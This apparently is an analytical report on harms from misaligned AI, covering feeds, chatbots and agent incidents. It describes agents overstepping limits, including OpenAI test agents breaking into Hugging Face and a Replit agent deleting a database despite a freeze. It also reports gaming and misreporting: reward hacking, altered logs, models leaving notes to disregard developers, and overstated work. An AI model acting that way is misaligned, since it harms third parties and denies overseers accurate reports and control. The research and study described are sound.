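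In a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025, with 981 participants, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more.

Some of this harm would come from capability failures rather than competent misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented. That lack of robustness is a capability failure, whereas agreeing with a delusion because users reward agreement is competent misalignment. Both could easily occur in the same conversation, and a court would have little reason to separate them.

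### Misalignment or a conflict of interest?

Someone could object that many of these systems were not misaligned. Meta presumably wanted people to spend more time on Instagram, and its software achieved this. Cigarettes also do what their manufacturers want, and people don't call them misaligned. On this view, harm from feeds comes from a familiar kind of conflict between a company and the public, which happens to involve AI. Lawsuits and regulation would help, but research on giving AI systems the right objective would not help much, because the company would still choose the profitable one.

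The earlier definition of competent misalignment includes such conflicts, but that may only mean the definition is too broad. The owners' actions after they learned of a problem are more informative. The manufacturer of the cost-predicting algorithm helped to correct it, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Neither company seems to have wanted the harmful behaviour, so the objection does not apply to them.

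Social media feeds are a less clear case. They often fail to give users what they say they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when participants set up feeds around values they had chosen, the order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement-based feeds. The conflict is therefore partly between a company and its users, and some of it may be unnecessary. In an experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026), a feed that gave less prominence to extreme users reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable.

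Enjoyment doesn't itself earn a platform money, though. In the published version of Piccardi and colleagues' study, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X, according to ScienceBlog, whereas the 2024 version found no significant difference. If hostility does keep people scrolling, a company has a reason to leave it in, and the objection is largely right about the remedy, because better methods for measuring what users value would help only companies that wanted to use them.

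If we accept the objection, most of the harm from feeds would no longer count as misalignment, but the harm from the health-care algorithm and the sycophantic update still would.

### Scale and certainty

Crashes and diagnostic errors are much better documented than the harms from feeds and chatbots, but they affect fewer people.

| Source of harm | Scale | What is known about the harm |
|---|---|---|
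| Crashes of automated vehicles | At least 13 fatal crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot by 2024 | Deaths are certain; causes are clear where investigators had full data |
| Missed sepsis cases | Hundreds of hospitals used the software | Errors are well measured; resulting deaths are not |
| Health care allocated by cost | Millions of patients | Unfair selection is well measured at one centre; effects on health are not |
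| Feeds ranked by engagement | Billions of users | Small, short-term effects on feelings; lasting harm is disputed |
| Sycophantic chatbots | Hundreds of millions of users | Harmful conversations are documented; their effect on suicides and delusions is unknown |

With so many users, even a tiny effect could outweigh everything else in the table. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million users had the same rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no influence at all:

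800 million × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000

We would therefore expect a handful of tragic cases whether chatbots made suicide more likely, made it less likely or had no effect. If they raised the suicide rate by 1%, they would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, about ten times as many as in the earlier hypothetical example of delayed sepsis treatment. They would prevent the same number if they lowered the rate by 1% by being available at night and telling people where to get help.

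Lawsuits can't show which is true, because people a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. A better test would randomly assign large groups of users to more or less agreeable versions of the same chatbot, with the same crisis safeguards in both, and compare suicide attempts between the groups. AI companies already run randomised trials to find out which version people prefer.

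## AI agents that pursued the wrong goal in 2025 and 2026

Feeds and chatbots harm people mainly through the content they show. Agents can also run code, spend money and change files, so an agent with the wrong objective can do damage without persuading anyone. In the most serious known case, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 while trying to pass a test. The recorded harm from such agents is still small and consists mostly of compromised computers, lost data and wasted time.

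### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had left out many of the safeguards in its commercial products to see the models' full abilities (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

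Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way to reach the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, at most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

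According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used systems belonging to customers of two other companies. Inside OpenAI, agents had already overloaded a research service until it failed on 4 July, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data.

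Nobody has published a total cost for the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, but this was not an estimate of the loss. OpenAI also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold, according to the journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi. The break-in was one reason for the pause, but OpenAI was also worried about signs of misalignment in its unreleased models. METR estimates that its investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days to study the attack.

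### A great deal of work for no gain

Most of the agents that caused trouble had tasks they could not do. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unsolvable because the target program can't be broken into using the specified weakness. The agent that set up the main message board had already concluded that its own task was unsolvable, and its first message asked for ideas.

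Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks. The published paper on ExploitGym describes a second check, on whether the agent used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, but the agents assumed it did and spent days trying to fool it. The break-in earned them no higher score.

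OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to look up solutions. METR thinks the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. One of the main coordinating agents also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be running the test's target programs. METR could not establish why it hoped this, and the agents sent to check found no connection.

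The agents' teamwork was similarly uneven. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and built shared tools, and METR believes they achieved things no single agent could have. But they also overwrote each other's files and made confident predictions that soon proved wrong. One agent invited the others to veto a plan, then went ahead after about 40 seconds.

This case does not fit the working test neatly. In one sense the break-in happened through ignorance, because an agent that knew how OpenAI scored the test would have handed in the flag and left Hugging Face alone. But that ignorance was dangerous only because the agents were pursuing a passing score by almost any means. An equally ignorant agent that aimed to do the task as instructed would have reported that it was stuck. If the second check had been real, more skilled agents would have had a better chance of defeating it. Competent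 misalignment is the better label, although the agents' competence at hacking did not extend to choosing a target.

### Explaining the behaviour

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

The evidence on reward hacking comes from earlier training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that this sort of probing and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both increased as the run went on. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training in which agents collaborate through an official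 tool.

Agents rarely gave up, which gave these habits more time to show. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

The agents' written reasoning gives the clearest evidence that they influenced one another. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the board in the hours before the attack and found that over 90% took part. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left.

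METR's account supports OpenAI's on the impossible tasks and the influence of other agents. METR did not test OpenAI's explanation of how training produced the behaviour, because that was outside the agreed scope. It also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, because they were far too long for people. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

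OpenAI's and METR's accounts seem to conflict on whether agents altered the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions affected those logs. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave it. These were small, obvious tests, and METR could not rule out subtler ones. Both agree that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, with little or no sign that they were trying to deceive people.

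Yoshua Bengio's essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (11 September 2026) proposes a more general explanation. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that a system trained by trial and error keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. If a scoring program fails to detect a successful cheat, the cheat earns a reward and becomes more likely next time. When several agents have overlapping goals, communicating helps them all, so coordination needs no special explanation. Bengio presents these ideas as hypotheses, and OpenAI's finding about the copied software library is good evidence for the first.

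It's less clear that reward-seeking explains the coordination. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from them. Many thought they had already ruined their chances of success and had little to lose, but at least one had a very large budget left. A habit of cooperating, carried over from training, fits this behavior better than each agent pursuing its own score.

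OpenAI and Bengio also disagree about how unusual the incident was. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long-running agents and messages from peers. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless companies change how they train them. There is evidence on both sides. Scientific American reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents sometimes exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Impossible tasks are therefore not necessary for this behaviour. But when OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, it found that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. A reduction that large would be hard to dismiss, but the result is early and comes from a test that OpenAI designed after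 the event.

### The deleted database

A year earlier, a much simpler case had raised the question of whether an agent had blundered or ignored its orders. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it himself. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began keeping test databases separate from live ones.

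The agent wrote that it saw what looked like an empty database and "panicked". This is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the cause. If the agent did mistake the database for an empty one, the deletion was a capability failure, because a more capable agent would have checked. It's also hard to name an objective that the deletion served, since it did nothing to help finish Lemkin's app.

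The agent broke the freeze even though it had received a clear instruction. A more skilled agent that still gave more weight to making progress than to an order to stop would also break a freeze, but it would do less damage. Lemkin also complained that the agent had earlier covered up bugs with invented data and false test results, which suggests that it gave too much weight to appearing to succeed. Most likely, a misaligned tendency led the agent to act despite the freeze, and a mistake made the action destructive.

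Replit could have tested this by repeatedly giving the same agent the same code freeze while varying whether the database looked empty and whether the agent was stuck. The Hugging Face case needs less guesswork, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued it.

### The German wiki and OpenAI's disclosures

Other OpenAI agents had set up a message board on someone else's property before the Hugging Face agents did. DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years. From 24 May 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were doing timed web-search exercises and used the wiki to share answers. When a moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages,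 backup pages appeared in response. The editing stopped on 22 June.

The public learned of this in September, when outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in research publications. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security breach and disclosed its part the day after making the connection.

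Two weeks later OpenAI announced a procedure for reporting such cases. Any employee can flag a case for the company's safety and alignment teams to review (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, take longer. The scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

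The first six reports included one about a model in training that left notes telling its later self to disregard messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such notes. Another model left notes advising itself to "be transparent only if asked" about its mistakes. A third searched for a county's earnings figures, tried to get them with access keys that other people had exposed online, failed, and made the figures up. This is better evidence of bluffing than an invented legal citation, because the record includes the model's failed search.

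*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one of the newest reports, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. Its reasoning repeatedly included questions about whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of its answers correct anyway, which is the kind of mistake Bengio warns about. In another of the newest reports, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

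Fried and Sabin report that many security experts described these incidents less dramatically and said basic controls could have prevented many of them. OpenAI accepts part of this, saying that its controls were inadequate and that its models improved faster than it expected. Its technical report also describes missed warnings. An internal team saw agents using a message board in late May, and an alert on 27 June led staff to the test that later produced the attack, but they decided the test did not need to stop. As with the wrongful arrests, people could have prevented much of the harm without fixing the AI system.

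### Cases that users reported

Companies' disclosures come mostly from training and testing. To find cases from ordinary use, researchers collected more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions that people had posted on X. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 related to scheming, which roughly means that an AI system covertly pursued something its user did not want. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold over that period.

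The method is useful because it doesn't depend on a company's willingness to publish. But the 698 incidents are about 0.4% of the transcripts, and this percentage is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. People post conversations because something surprising happened, and they seldom post the ones in which an agent did its job. Screenshots can leave out the instruction that prompted the behaviour, and some may be jokes or fakes. The sample also misses any deception that fooled the user. As with the yearly totals in incident databases, the rise may partly reflect wider use, and by March more people had heard of scheming and knew what to look for.

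The incidents also include both misalignment and capability failures. Common Dreams describes one in which Anthropic's coding agent tried to get Google's Gemini to transcribe a YouTube video and got past Gemini's copyright objections by pretending that the user had a hearing impairment. The agent was serving its user at the expense of someone else. Other users reported agents that claimed to have finished tasks they could not do. The underlying failure in those cases was a lack of capability, but the false reports made it worse because the users had no reason to check.

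METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and more selective, listing 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs.

In September, Axios reported a far higher count of tens of thousands of incidents, most with no known real-world harm. Totals of 19, 44, 698 and tens of thousands can all be accurate because there is no agreed definition of a single incident. The Hugging Face attack is one incident if we count events, about 700 if we count the agents that took part, and far more if we count each message in which they planned it.

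### The damage so far

Sorting the known cases by the damage they did is more informative than counting them.

| Type of damage | Cases | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | Hugging Face, OpenAI's research systems, customers of two other companies | 41 servers and four private code repositories at Hugging Face |
| Data taken without permission | Government hospital statistics, private datasets | 24 years of bed data and limited private data |
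| Data destroyed | Replit | Records on more than 1,200 executives, later restored |
| Money spent without permission | Cryptocurrency wallet | One payment |
| Disruption | German wiki, OpenAI's research service, a gym's booking system | About 17,000 unwanted posts, an outage and a cancelled reservation |
| Injury or death | None reported | None |

Most of these incidents have been minor. In one, according to a column in Newsday, a user asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top. The user moved from fourth place to third.

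Agents with the wrong goal have done far less total damage than automated vehicles, some of which have been in fatal crashes. The Hugging Face attack matters more for judging the worst plausible event, because the same agents could have endangered lives in the network of a hospital or power company, even if they had only been looking for test answers.

The published cases probably misrepresent how common the behaviour is. OpenAI dominates the list partly because it publishes more, and a company that looked less carefully would appear safer. METR notes that agents from other companies have improvised message boards too. Some incidents from the autumn may also still be undiscovered, since all four that OpenAI added in October had happened in June, and it did not know about three of them until August or September.

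Test results could overstate or understate the harm agents do in ordinary use. OpenAI's tests combined weak safeguards, very long runs and many impossible tasks. Few customers would combine all three, so agents should misbehave less often in ordinary use. But customers also give agents access to their email, bank accounts and live databases, which a test environment is supposed to exclude, so each failure could do more harm. To estimate the harm, researchers would need the number of serious violations per million tasks in ordinary use, with the usual safeguards on. OpenAI has already searched millions of training and test runs for this kind of behaviour, so it could probably calculate that rate for its own products.

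## Experiments on how AI models fail

Reports of real incidents seldom show whether a system would fail the same way again. In an experiment, researchers can give a model the same task 30 times and compare the results. When a task has a clear right answer, a model's mistakes often vary between attempts, which usually suggests a lack of skill. On tasks that are extremely hard or whose results are hard to check, models often err in one direction by making their work look more successful than it is, which is closer to competent misalignment.

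### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent models' mistakes are. They did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Their method comes from statistics and splits error into two parts. *Bias* is the gap between the right answer and a model's average answer, and *variance* is how much individual answers scatter around that average. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, its error is all bias. If its readings are right on average but jump around, its error is all variance. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

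error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose two models answer a question with four options, where A is correct, and each is right in 10% of runs. The first model answers B in all the other runs. The second spreads its wrong answers evenly over B, C and D. To calculate the error, we write every answer, including the correct one, as 1 for its own option and 0 for the other three. A wrong answer differs from the correct one by 1 on two options, so its squared error is 2. Both models are wrong in 90% of runs, so both have an average squared error of 1.8.

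| | Repeats one wrong answer | Spreads its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer (A, B, C, D) | 0.1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Squared bias | 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 | 0.9² + 3 × 0.3² = 1.08 |
| Variance (1.8 minus squared bias) | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Incoherence | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The paper's main results use a different measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, the first model in the example has an incoherence of about 0.11 and the second about 0.73. Hägele and colleagues also ran their analysis with squared error and found similar patterns.

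The idea goes back to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by Sohl-Dickstein, who later worked on the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein doubted an assumption behind many fears about advanced AI, that a very intelligent system would pursue a single goal relentlessly, because people are intelligent and yet often undermine themselves. In a small survey, five scientists ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how consistently they pursue their goals. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and noted that the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Intelligent beings may also look incoherent only because their plans are hard for others to follow.

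### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which are now well behind the best models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

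The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Because harder tasks take more reasoning, the researchers checked whether difficulty explained the pattern by dividing the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

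The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Compared with smaller models, their errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained very small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

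Averaging several answers to the same question made errors less incoherent, because it reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged. With ten answers, variance falls to about a tenth. Averaging works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file. Using the official settings to let models reason for longer also helped slightly in most cases.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

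### Objections to the measure

Critics of the paper object that consistency between attempts is not the same as having a coherent goal. An agent trying to pass a test by any means might search for the answers in one run and attack the grading software in the next, so its actions would vary a great deal even though its goal stayed the same. If it fooled the grader every time, a measure based on the grader's results would record no error.

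Conversely, a consistent mistake need not come from a goal. A model that has learned a false date will give the same wrong answer every time, and a broken program that always prints "B" is coherent by this measure. Bias therefore includes both competent misalignment and ordinary ignorance. For example, in the experiment with very small models, the smallest ones missed the target because they lacked the capacity to follow the procedure, not because they had a different goal.

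The measure also depends on how often a model is right. Suppose a model answers A correctly in 90% of runs and answers B in the other 10%. Its squared bias is 0.02 and its variance is 0.18, so its incoherence is 0.9. The model in the earlier example, which answered B in 90% of runs, scored 0.1. Each model makes only one kind of mistake, but the more accurate one scores as far more incoherent. If the mistake were breaking into another company's server, an agent that did it in one run out of ten would count as mostly incoherent, even if it carried out each break-in skilfully.

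Other critics dispute the finding about long reasoning. For some questions, a short argument may make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers even if long reasoning didn't make models less coherent. The comparison of shorter and longer attempts doesn't rule this out.

The researchers admitted that their original blog post had overstated what the results imply for much more advanced AI, and they revised it. They also renamed the measure "error-incoherence" to make clear that it describes only the mix of errors. They still defend their main inference, that a model with a hidden goal should fail in a consistent direction, so its errors would appear as bias. They also consider measured trends a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

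That reply works only if the hidden goal affects the model's answers in the test. A model that behaved well in tests and pursued its goal elsewhere would show no such bias.

Hägele and colleagues point out a limit that is more important for harm before 2030. They distinguish bias from a model failing to learn its training objective from bias due to developers choosing the wrong objective. They believe their tasks involved very little of the second kind, and worry that it could dominate as other errors shrink. The cost-predicting health-care algorithm and the flattering ChatGPT update both had objectives that rewarded the wrong thing. The experiments are therefore modest evidence that current models rarely develop stable goals of their own, but they provide little evidence about the harm from badly chosen proxy measures.

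### Reliability improves more slowly than accuracy

A company that wants an agent to handle refunds needs to know more than how often it succeeds on average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
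- **Robustness:** whether it still works when a tool fails, a date format changes or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its chance of success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much damage results.

They measure the consistency of results with a simple formula, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed:

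consistency = (2p − 1)²

The formula deliberately measures consistency separately from skill. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, because its results are predictable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0 because nobody can predict what it will do next.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over two years of releases, the models became much better at completing tasks but only slightly more reliable. The leading developers' models had similar reliability scores. Consistency and predictability needed the most work. These results date from early 2026, so they don't cover the newest models.

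Unreliability matters more when tasks depend on each other. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step and the outcomes are independent, its chance of completing ten steps in a row is only 35%:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Most of these failures count as capability failures under the working test, because a steadier agent with the same objective would avoid them. Cases where an agent breaks a rule are harder to classify. In the Replit incident, which Rabanser and colleagues use as one motivation for their study, an agent deleted a database. It may have both misread the situation and given too little weight to an order.

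They leave safety out of the overall reliability score, because an average can hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score has some of the same weakness:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

Low-severity violations count as 0.25 and high-severity ones as 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 40% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.9, as one that commits high-severity violations in 10%, though most companies would much prefer the first agent.

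### How often agents cheat

Since December 2026, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has compared how often AI agents cheat. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The table gives the average share of runs in which each of a selection of these models cheated. The figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

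| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

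That example could be a capability failure or misalignment, and a single cheating rate can include both. If the agent did not realise anyone needed the file, a more capable agent would have left it alone. If it knew and deleted the file anyway, greater skill would not have helped.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's own tests of hacking ability. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not part of the task, or probed the testing software for the answer. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to enter AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

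Asking the models about their behaviour was a poor way to detect cheating. They called their cheating wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the cheating in at least those runs.

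Cheating rates from different tests are not comparable, because they depend on the instructions and on how carefully someone reads the records. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found far more cheating on a set of hacking tasks than earlier audits had. Telling the models not to cheat greatly reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and a few models cheated more. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that its figures represent what its review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

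### Work that looks better than it is

Cheating is harder to define when no program scores an AI model's work, and the problem there is more often that models exaggerate what they have done. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that, during months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often skipped the difficult parts of long or hard-to-check tasks, said they had finished and played down the problems.

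In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

In another case, a model had to build a set of puzzles that require several steps of reasoning, but it ruined them by giving away an intermediate answer in the questions. When Greenblatt asked to see some examples, the model presented them neatly without mentioning the flaw. It identified the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

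Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it comes mainly from training that rewards work for looking good when graders can't easily check it. On this account, the models have learned a collection of habits that earned rewards, and have no long-term plan or wish to sabotage anyone.

The puzzle case is fairly good evidence of misalignment, because the model could find the flaw. But it may not have looked for flaws until someone asked, and a good researcher would have looked unprompted. Greenblatt accepts that many of the cases could be partly capability failures.

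The direction of the errors is more informative. If the models were just careless, they should sometimes report that a finished task was incomplete or that good work was bad, but Greenblatt almost never saw them express doubt about their own work. Random mistakes would not produce such a one-sided pattern, though overconfidence could.

These are one person's impressions, without a count of how often each problem occurred. Greenblatt also gave the models unusually hard tasks and let them run for long periods without supervision, and says that people who work closely with them on ordinary programming should see these problems much less often.

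An AI agent doing AI research could also both get weak results and overstate them. For example, an agent asked to invent a better way of training AI models might achieve a small fraction of the improvement it was aiming for but report a success.

In this invented example, the poor method would come from a lack of skill. The exaggerated report could have the same cause, if the agent misjudged its own experiments, or it could come from training that rewarded impressive reports. Most tests of AI research would miss the problem because, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out, they use narrow tasks with easily verified results.

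Asking a second AI to check the work helps only partly. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often accepted misleading reports and were more likely to find cheating if their instructions described what to look for. A run that cheated could get a better review than an honest one because it seemed to have achieved more. With a lot of effort, Greenblatt fixed about 80% of one such problem and about half of another.

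### Does cheating fall as models improve?

In Gray Swan's comparison, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of the newest had the lowest rate. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within days of each other, but Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

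A falling rate on a fixed test can also be misleading, because cheating is most common on tasks that a model can't do honestly. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of the tasks within its ability and 40% of those beyond it. On a test where a fifth of the tasks are too hard, it cheats in 8.8% of runs:

(80% × 1%) + (20% × 40%) = 8.8%

Its successor has exactly the same habits but finds only 2% of the tasks too hard:

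(98% × 1%) + (2% × 40%) ≈ 1.8%

These figures are invented, but they show how the rate could fall by four-fifths without the model becoming more honest. If customers then gave the new model harder work, the rate would rise again.

Greenblatt's experience is consistent with this. Opus 4.6 cheated much more often than Opus 4.5, but Greenblatt had started giving the models harder tasks around the time Opus 4.6 came out.

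Impossible tasks avoid this difficulty because they stay impossible however capable the models become. Greenblatt notes that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of Anthropic's impossible tasks, even when clearly told not to, and that earlier Claude models cheated at similar rates. This suggests that greater skill alone had not made the models more willing to admit they couldn't do a task. Newer models may have improved, but we can't tell from Gray Swan's ordinary tasks. Most of the OpenAI agents that discussed their work before the Hugging Face break-in were also stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

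### From test rates to harm

A cheating rate of 0.8% does not mean that an agent will do something harmful in 0.8% of its work. Gray Swan gives each of its 25 scenarios equal weight, whereas customers use agents for some tasks far more than others, and many of those tasks offer no tempting shortcut. If a company gives agents 10,000 tasks a day and one in a hundred resembles Gray Swan's scenarios, the expected number of cheats is:

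10,000 × 1% × 0.8% = 0.8 a day for GPT-6.2 Astra

10,000 × 1% × 62.8% ≈ 63 a day for Gemini 3.8 Flash

The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and the results are proportional to it. If the share of such tasks is similar for both models, the ratio of their results is more reliable than either result alone.

The damage from each instance of cheating also varies widely, from an answer copied off the internet to an attack on a hospital's network. AISI warns that cheating could become more harmful even if its rate stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

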